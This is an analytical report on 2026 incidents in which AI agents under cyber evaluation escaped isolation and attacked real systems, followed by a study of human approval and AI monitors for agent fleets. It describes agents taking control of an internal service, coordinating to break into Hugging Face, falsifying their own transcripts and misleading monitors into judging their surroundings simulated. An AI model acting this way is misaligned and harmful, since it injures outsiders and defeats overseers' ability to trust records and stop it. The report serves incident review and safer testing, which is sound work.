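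AISI traces the incident partly to its own decisions. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, an error in the task prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended scope.

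AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. General monitoring of AISI's network had raised the alert because the agent used an anonymity service that few legitimate programs need. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

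The sandbox worked as AISI intended, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. But AISI had designed it to protect AISI, so it did not protect the software maintainer.

### OpenAI and the alert on 27 June

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents had no direct access to the internet and obtained software packages through an internal service. Agents used flaws in that service to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a series of warnings before this happened.

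- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service, along with some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
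- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, so OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials.
- On 7 July, after blocking the known flaws, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- From 8 July, agents exploited a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
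- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it identified its agents as the likely cause, told Hugging Face and began containment.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI shut the service down on 5 July but restarted testing two days later. According to its report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered, although responders had seen the board eight days earlier. OpenAI had fixed a flaw in the software without finding out how its agents were using it, and the agents found another way out once testing resumed.

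The agents' reason for attacking was also visible early. In May, during training, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that depended on files it could not reach, and the agent tried to get past the network controls. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the outside tester in cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The OpenAI case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI's model was also told that it had no internet access, and it attacked a real site whose address matched the name of a fictional target.

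*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) lists an incident with Meta's Muse Spark model among those that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) also names Google and China's Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by agents, a broader category than attacks on outsiders during tests.

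According to SC Media, Irregular says its customers' disclosures all trace back to the same underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, so the accounts don't quite match unless Irregular is using "scenario" more broadly. Either way, one supplier's error affected several developers, and each could have approved its own instructions without finding it.

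### The cases compared

| | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | Irregular built the exercises; Anthropic's instructions put no limit on where to look | AISI, with errors in some prompts and no rule about outsiders | OpenAI, using a benchmark with some impossible tasks |
| Isolation assumed | No internet access | Separation from AISI's own systems, with internet access left open | No direct internet access; packages from an internal service |
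| Who noticed | Anthropic, searching old records | AISI's security team, from unusual traffic | OpenAI's on-call staff in June; Hugging Face and then OpenAI in July |
| How long it took | About three months for the earliest case disclosed in July, seven for the one from January | Three days to the alert, then an hour to contain | 23 days from the June alert to containment, nine from the start of the break-in |
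| What stopped it | No person during the runs; one model stopped itself | A maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended all runs | Activity fell as many runs ended on 12 July; containment came on 20 July |

Anthropic's July figures work out to about one incident per 23,500 runs, and AISI's to one per 12. AISI's agents were not 2,000 times as dangerous as those in Anthropic's figures, and both sets of tests included Mythos 5.

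Much of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic searched runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it has not said how many had a working connection. AISI counted the runs of a single exercise in which the connection was open by design. Anthropic's six runs are those in which a model got into somebody's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's most serious case, the rejected code, might not have counted under Anthropic's definition.

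The runs were not independent of each other either. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The effect was much stronger at OpenAI, where about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents launched joined the attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board. That fraction is not a failure rate in the usual sense, because most of the 700 joined something that other agents had started.

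### Was it an operational failure or an alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend and respect the limits they set. The models had followed their instructions and acted on a false premise that those instructions gave them.

AISI concluded instead that the configuration did not fully explain the agent's behaviour in its own August case, because in some runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and it sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules.

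Anthropic's July account included a finding that was difficult to reconcile with its own view. In all four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name, it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason. By the end of August, Anthropic blamed both operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, Anthropic (2026) said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

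Anthropic had changed its mind after running experiments. Its researchers restarted models from points in the original transcripts, edited the evidence they saw and checked whether they still attacked. When Mythos 5 received clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs without the task history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from a real system, which suggests that having a task to finish had distorted the original model's judgement.

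The replays also weakened Anthropic's tentative suggestion, in the July account, that more advanced models might respond better. An internal research model had identified its target as real and stopped without prompting, but in most replays it continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance. There is other evidence of improvement. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 per cent figure is hard to interpret.

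#### The October studies of the AISI incident

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of the attack on the software maintainer. Anthropic replayed the transcript from a point before the attack began, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent, according to Kumari. The models were all in the same situation, so the open connection cannot explain the difference.

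Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that explicitly warning Mythos 5 before the attack that its actions could harm real people reduced the attack rate from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of replays, and clear evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised that only to 5 per cent. Anthropic calls this "momentum". The model seemed to continue because its own progress notes presented the approach as already settled.

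AISI's results seem less encouraging than Anthropic's. The Indian Express reports that AISI's researchers repeatedly edited a summary of the model's work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. The summary described what Mythos 5 had already done, so the experiment may be closer to Anthropic's replays of an attack in progress than to its replays with an early warning. That could explain the different results, but so could differences between the simulations.

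AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The report found similar results in models from other developers, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

By October, Anthropic and AISI no longer disagreed much about whether alignment had played a part. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which is surely right. An open connection let an agent reach a stranger's systems, but the model's reasoning led it to attack them. The connection matters more to people planning a test, because they can control it. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The reasoning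 is the greater worry for people deciding whether to deploy an agent, since many deployed agents have real connections by design.

### Can testers trust an agent's records?

Both the dispute over cause and Anthropic's search for old incidents relied on transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows why transcripts alone may not be enough. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to the message board.

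Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had read about the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flags as intended. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

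The same belief led agents to research how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts. Some found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. Agents had successfully falsified something in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, or about 90 transcripts if that share applies to the whole set. All the falsification METR found was small in scale, but it may have missed other cases.

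As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented the check that worried the agents, and the flags the agents had already worked out would have been accepted. This makes the finding more troubling for evaluators in general, because an agent that expects to be judged by its transcript has a reason to alter the transcript whether or not the check is real.

Investigators can guard against transcript tampering by comparing transcripts with records the agent could not change, such as logs from the network or from the service it contacted. SC Media reports that in the OpenAI case, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from its own side of the intrusion. A command that appears in the target's logs but not in the agent's transcript would be a strong sign of tampering.

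An unaltered transcript can mislead as well. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run would have caught its three main incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning persuaded them that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that could block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

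METR's figures are uncertain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity.

### A procedure for safer testing

The incidents suggest seven precautions for testing a capable agent. They overlap deliberately, because each of them can fail.

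1. Write down the scope. The instructions should list the systems the agent may touch, the methods it may not use and what it should do if it meets a system that isn't on the list. Anthropic thinks a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether, and more explicit wording sharply reduced attacks in AISI's later simulations of GPT-6 Astra. The instructions also have to be true. Telling an agent that it has no internet access when it does gives it a reason to treat real companies as props.

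2. Verify the isolation. A supplier's assurance that a network is closed is an assumption, and someone should test it from inside the machine the agent will use. It is also worth checking that the fictional companies in an exercise don't share names or web addresses with real ones. These checks need repeating whenever someone changes the configuration.

3. Justify internet access case by case. Access should be off unless someone explains in writing why this test needs it, which destinations it needs and for how long. If the agent only needs to download tools, testers can often put them on the machine beforehand. The justification should expire when a more capable model arrives, because AISI's mistake was to keep relying on a judgement it had made about weaker ones.

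4. Make sure the task can be solved, and let the agent give up. Testers can't always tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable, so some impossible tasks will get through. An agent needs a way to report that it is stuck and end the run without penalty. In Anthropic's January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

5. Monitor the run live. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all had records of what their agents were doing, but in most cases nobody read them in time. A live monitor should watch actions and network traffic as well as the model's reasoning, and it should be able to block an action while people investigate.

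6. Name a person with the authority to stop the test. This person needs written conditions for stopping, so that an on-call engineer doesn't have to weigh a vague alert against an expensive evaluation. An agent that leaves its permitted network or contacts another agent without authorisation should be enough. There should also be conditions for restarting, including an explanation of what the agents were doing. OpenAI's tests resumed on 7 July without one.

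7. Keep enough information to review past runs. SC Media's columnist argues that every evaluation should leave a receipt showing which version ran, under what configuration, who approved it and what has changed since. If a supplier discovers an error months later, its customers can then find the affected runs. They should also search old runs when another organisation reports an incident, as Anthropic did.

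In the replays of Mythos 5, a warning before the attack worked far better than one during it, so testers have to make the scope clear before the run begins. During the run, they need to be able to stop the agent from outside, because it may continue even when it has evidence that it is hurting somebody.

An agent tested on a closed network can't download tools, so it may fail at tasks a real attacker could do with them. Testers should therefore report its score as a lower limit on its ability. A fully simulated internet, like the one AISI later used for Astra, avoids the danger, but the model may detect that it isn't real. Fine-grained network controls are a compromise between the two, but they can fail too. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant to restrict their access.

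Most companies will rarely face this choice in full. The firm with the invoice agent can use simulated services and leave the product's safeguards on. The trade-offs are hardest when a test is meant to find out how much damage a model could do.

### What testers had changed by December 2026

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations live and reassess how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made all three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work. It describes this as the first phase, with more still to be done.

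Anthropic resumed its paused tests at the end of August. According to ITPro, it moved high-risk cyber tests into stronger sandboxes, added a system that blocks attempts to escape or reach the internet, and assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Outside testers must now use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor continuously and confirm whether each task is possible. Before testing, they must also let the model search the sandbox for weaknesses while people watch closely. These rules cover most of the seven precautions and apply them to suppliers, where Anthropic's own incidents began.

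OpenAI published a plan to strengthen containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Its commitment to centralise incident response addresses the gap between what responders saw in June and what leaders knew in July. Most of the evidence that these changes work comes from the organisations that made them, and it largely concerns failures they already know about.

METR (2026) also checked its own evaluations, and said on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to develop shared technical practices with the industry. AISI said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers, so for now the main rules against a testing company leaving its network open are those set by its customers.

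Independent findings on the Anthropic and AISI incidents have been slower to arrive. Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, but METR does not appear to have published the results by December. METR did publish two other reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report. A November study examined how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this study is separate from the work on the hacking incidents. AISI also planned a METR review and was still settling its scope in August. AISI's own researchers conducted the investigation it published in October.

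METR's report on OpenAI, published on 26 August, concentrated on how the agents behaved from 7 July onwards. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, and METR did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. The only public account of the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue therefore comes from OpenAI.

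## Can people oversee agents when there are thousands of them?

One clerk can approve every payment that a single invoice agent proposes. A company with a thousand agents, each taking 200 actions a day, has 200,000 actions a day to oversee. If 2 per cent of them need a person's approval and each approval takes two minutes, the company needs about 133 hours of review a day, or roughly 22 reviewers working six hours each.

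If the company grows to 10,000 agents and keeps the same staff, they can still review only about 4,000 actions a day at their current pace. Either the share of actions sent to a person falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, or the staff review all 40,000 actions that meet the old standard and spend 12 seconds on each.

Reviewing a smaller share of actions is safe only if the company picks the right ones to review. If one in every thousand actions that meet the old standard for review would do serious harm, a thousand agents produce four harmful actions a day, and reviewers see all four. Ten thousand agents produce 40. A company that reviewed 4,000 of the 40,000 actions at random would let about 36 harmful ones through each day. A company with a good risk ranking, which sent 90 per cent of the harmful actions to a reviewer, would still let four through, as many as the thousand agents produced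 in total. Reviewers at both companies would handle about 4,000 requests a day, so they couldn't tell from their workload which method their company used.

These figures also assume that reviewers stop every harmful action they see, and the available evidence is against that.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic published the figure in August to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an AI monitor, so it had an interest in showing that the requests worked badly.

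An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Most of a programming agent's commands are routine, so a reviewer who read every one with perfect judgement might approve 99 per cent. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, not because they think it is unsafe.

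An approval rate can reveal carelessness only if someone knows which requests should have been refused. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

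The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they also knew that somebody was evaluating them. The decline over a session probably reflects fatigue, although the people who reach the fiftieth request may also be those who click fastest. Even with these caveats, the 13.6 per cent figure is unlikely to be reassuring.

By June 2026, many users no longer reviewed each command. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

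Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to supervising the work and stepping in when needed.

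That is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a safety measure. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interruption.

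### Reviewing a machine that is usually right

Researchers described the underlying problem long before language models existed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, people become supervisors and lose the practice they need to intervene when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable automation less closely and tend to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence, which is called automation bias. These habits do the most damage when people have to stay alert for a rare event, as a reviewer does with 4,000 mostly harmless requests.

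*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than their overseers can follow. Repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. According to the framework, this can happen long before any particular failure gets through, so a company can't assume from a clean record that its reviewers are coping.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested reviewers by having 36 people with basic or better Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

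Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair, and a whole function takes longer to review than a single command. But if a competent review takes ten minutes instead of two, the company with a thousand agents needs 111 reviewers instead of 22.

The study also suggests that programming skill and feedback might make reviewers better. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. After participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out, the success rate rose from 28 to 51 per cent. An obvious failure also seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that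 came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A company could apply these findings by planting known-bad requests in the approval queue and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

Better displays may help people oversee agents less than hoped. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. In one case, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident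 that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this in a simulation. His imaginary reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20 per cent. After ℓ reviews, reliability is

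r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C set at 50, 39 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent all 125 of Turan's test actions, but only 22 per cent got through when the reviewer was sent 72 per cent of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from his assumption that reviewers tire, and he chose the curve without fitting it to real people. His test set was also unusual, because 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or ought to have been blocked. The simulation still makes clear that every harmless request uses up attention the reviewer may need for a dangerous one later.

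*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most work on the subject for being either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. The same criticism applies to the experiments described here, none of which tested trained reviewers on a queue from a thousand agents with their employer's money at stake.

### Must a person always be involved?

Two US officials gave different answers to this question at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that "[the] human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges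 and continuous monitoring.

The officials may disagree less than it seems. "In the loop" could mean approving each action or only supervising, and MeriTalk doesn't quote Phogat on which he meant. He also stressed keeping personal and law-enforcement information inside agency networks, and a single disclosure of that information could do permanent harm. Rojas's point was about staffing, and a shortage of reviewers doesn't make an unreviewed action safer. If an agency can't provide the oversight a task needs, it can decide not to give the task to agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the related argument that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has and needn't treat it as an inevitable result of greater capability.

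Several security practitioners go further than Rojas. Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, by a threat-management director in the aerospace industry, calls reliance on a human reviewer a "dangerous fallacy" when agents work at high speed. It recommends that people audit the rules and limits that govern agents rather than individual transactions. Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* compares a reviewer who checks 10 outputs a day with one who faces 100,000 and approves whatever arrives. Anthropic argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

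All of these sources keep people involved in oversight. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, calls human oversight essential but says it can't be the only control. In the Security Management article, a person approves every recommendation a new agent makes, and even established agents need a supervisor's approval for unusual requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

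The case for keeping human approval is strongest where nobody can undo the harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tests before deployment can't cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that checking outputs afterwards misses many errors. So where a mistake would be serious or irreversible, a person has to judge the action while the agent is working. Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, likewise calls for human authorisation that others can verify.

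Even this narrower rule can require many reviewers. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions customers' agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a thousand agents each taking 200 actions a day would need 1,600 daily approvals and about nine reviewers. Ten thousand agents would need 16,000, four times what the original 22 reviewers can handle. But the estimate counts actions such as emailing a customer, and most emails don't need a person's approval. Approval is worth keeping for actions that are both irreversible and serious, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

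Making requests rarer won't be enough. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands. Reviewers also need enough time and information to judge the few requests that remain. One option is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think about the problem before or while they receive a machine's help. For instance, a reviewer might have to enter the amount and payee she expects before the system shows her the agent's proposed payment.

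### Alternatives to approving each action

#### Approval by level of risk

Sorting actions by risk puts reviewers' time where it may matter most, but someone has to judge which actions are risky. Turan simulated three reviewers by giving language models different instructions, then had them label his 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers may agree more or less than these did, but if a company leaves the judgement to each department, the departments are likely to set very different thresholds for what counts as safe.

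A company can also have people approve plans instead of individual commands. One plan may cover dozens of commands, and Claude Code's users scrutinise plans more than individual commands. If a thousand agents each carried out two tasks a day, the 22 reviewers would have 2,000 plans to check and could spend four minutes on each. An agent might not follow its approved plan, so something else has to check its actions.

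#### Policies set in advance

A policy takes the same effort to write for ten agents as for ten thousand, but a gap in it can affect every agent it covers. If a company's rules let agents renew subscriptions that nobody authorised, and each of a thousand agents handles one such renewal a month, the company will have signed about a thousand unwanted contracts by the time the finance director reads the monthly summary.

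Policies can go wrong when people write them to stop interruptions. Many of the standing rules in Claude Code, for example, were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic now suspends the broadest ones while its monitor is on. A security team can avoid the problem by writing the policy itself and giving every exception an expiry date.

#### Sampling

A random sample of completed actions, like a random sample of test runs, reveals common mistakes but misses most rare ones. If agents put 3 per cent of actions under the wrong cost code, a 1 per cent sample of a day's 200,000 actions will contain about 60 examples, enough to notice the pattern. But if agents take four seriously harmful actions a day, the same sample would include one only about every 25 days, after the harm was done. Reviewing the sample would still take about 67 person-hours a day.

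#### Automatic limits

Fixed limits on spending, destinations or the number of records an agent can delete don't depend on anyone's attention. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team repeatedly exploited the lack of such controls, and that limits enforced outside the model were the effective defence. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. Anthropic's monitor caught it, but a cap on how many pods one command can affect would also have caught it, without requiring any judgement.

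Limits also have to apply to the whole fleet. With a cap of $500 a day per agent, a thousand agents can spend $500,000 a day.

Limits are much less useful when an agent does a normal amount of something for the wrong purpose. According to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity told the August conference that restricting an agent's privileges is like turning down one control, while governing its agency involves adjusting many, including context, intent and trust. He said the industry doesn't yet know how to govern agency. Emily Choi-Greene of ClearlyAI recommended narrowing agents' tasks and tools instead of relying on their perfect obedience, which leaves people fewer purposes to misjudge.

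### AI monitors

A monitor can read every action without getting tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's monitor, which examines a proposed action in two stages. A quick filter allows or blocks the action, erring towards blocking. If the filter blocks it, the monitor reasons about the action more carefully and confirms or lifts the block. When Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent and the full system 0.4 per cent.

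Careful reasoning also lifted some correct blocks. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, the quick filter missed 6.6 per cent and the full system missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

Other tests gave different results. Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, attacked the monitor with synthetic cases and helped Anthropic improve it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports an outside test that used only ambiguous requests.

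| Test of Claude Code's monitor | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements prompted by Apollo | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous requests | 81% |

The tests used different cases and sometimes different versions, so their results can't be meaningfully averaged. The monitor did best when the danger was clear from the action itself and worst when it depended on what the user had meant. A company therefore needs to test a monitor on borderline cases from its own agents.

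Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the monitor on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without the monitor, so the test provides little evidence about its effect. The result for OpenAI's Codex is better evidence of what a monitor can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's own automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70 per cent. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

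#### What the rates mean for a fleet

If the thousand agents' work resembled that of Anthropic's employees, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would produce 800 false alarms a day. The monitor would catch about three of the four seriously harmful actions. Only about one flag in 240 would be correct, so a person who reviewed every flag would again approve nearly every action they saw.

Claude Code avoids most of this by returning the refusal to the agent and telling it to find a safer approach. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run at that point.

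If 10,000 agents took 40 harmful actions a day between them, a monitor that missed 17 per cent would let about seven through. The company with the good risk ranking sent 36 of the 40 to a person, but reviewers who did no better than Anthropic's testers would stop only about five, so 35 of the 40 would go ahead. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different kinds of test, but the gap is large enough to support using a monitor for most of the work.

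#### When the monitor and the agent make the same mistake

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a monitor may take "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history when the user didn't mean that. An agent that overwrites the history has probably misread the request in the same way as the monitor, and a monitor is least useful when it shares the misunderstanding that caused the action.

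Anthropic reduces one source of shared error by showing the monitor only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The monitor doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it that the user has agreed to an action. But the agent and the monitor still both interpret the user's messages, and two models with similar training may misread them in the same way.

Adding a second monitor doesn't necessarily solve this. If two monitors each miss 17 per cent of dangerous actions and their errors are unrelated, about 3 per cent will get past both, but if the same ambiguous sentences mislead both, the figure stays close to 17 per cent. NVIDIA's red team reports that attackers routinely mislead models that act as judges.

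People and monitors can share blind spots too. Anthropic's study of testers provides a rough check. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor let through, or about 5 per cent, and 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that it blocked, or about 15 per cent. So the commands that the monitor missed were also harder for people to catch. Requiring approval from both the monitor and the tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person who clicks through the same requests as the monitor therefore adds almost nothing, though a slower, better-informed reviewer might add more.

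### What appears only at scale

#### Agents nobody has listed

Every rate in a company's oversight reports leaves out the agents that the company doesn't know about. If its register omits 2 per cent of 10,000 agents, 200 of them may be working without a monitor or a spending limit. They may also have no employee responsible for stopping them. At the October conference, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said that employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch".

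The article in Security Management makes a central register the first stage of adopting agents and recommends recording which systems each agent depends on. Thoughtworks wants a company's list of AI assets to be searchable, so that when someone discovers a flaw in a model, the security team can find every affected product without emailing each department. For oversight, each entry would also need to list the agent's owner, task and permissions, and a way to stop it.

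Agents are harder to list than laptops because some exist for only a few minutes. Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian compares them to cloud servers, which engineers create and delete too quickly to name. A company might register the template it uses to create short-lived agents and require each agent made from it to carry the template's identity. The company can then look for unregistered agents by comparing the register with its bills for model use and the credentials it has issued.

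The model's provider can't easily fill the gaps. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests through its programming interface into one agent's session, so it studied the actions in those requests individually. It may not know whether a thousand requests came from one agent or a hundred, or whether a person later reviewed the results.

#### Errors that spread

Agents that share information can turn one mistake into many. For instance, one invoice agent might record a supplier's prices in the wrong currency, and 200 other agents might then use that record to make payments. A reviewer who checks any of these payments against the record will find that it matches and approve it. Correcting the payments one at a time leaves the wrong record in place, where it will cause more errors.

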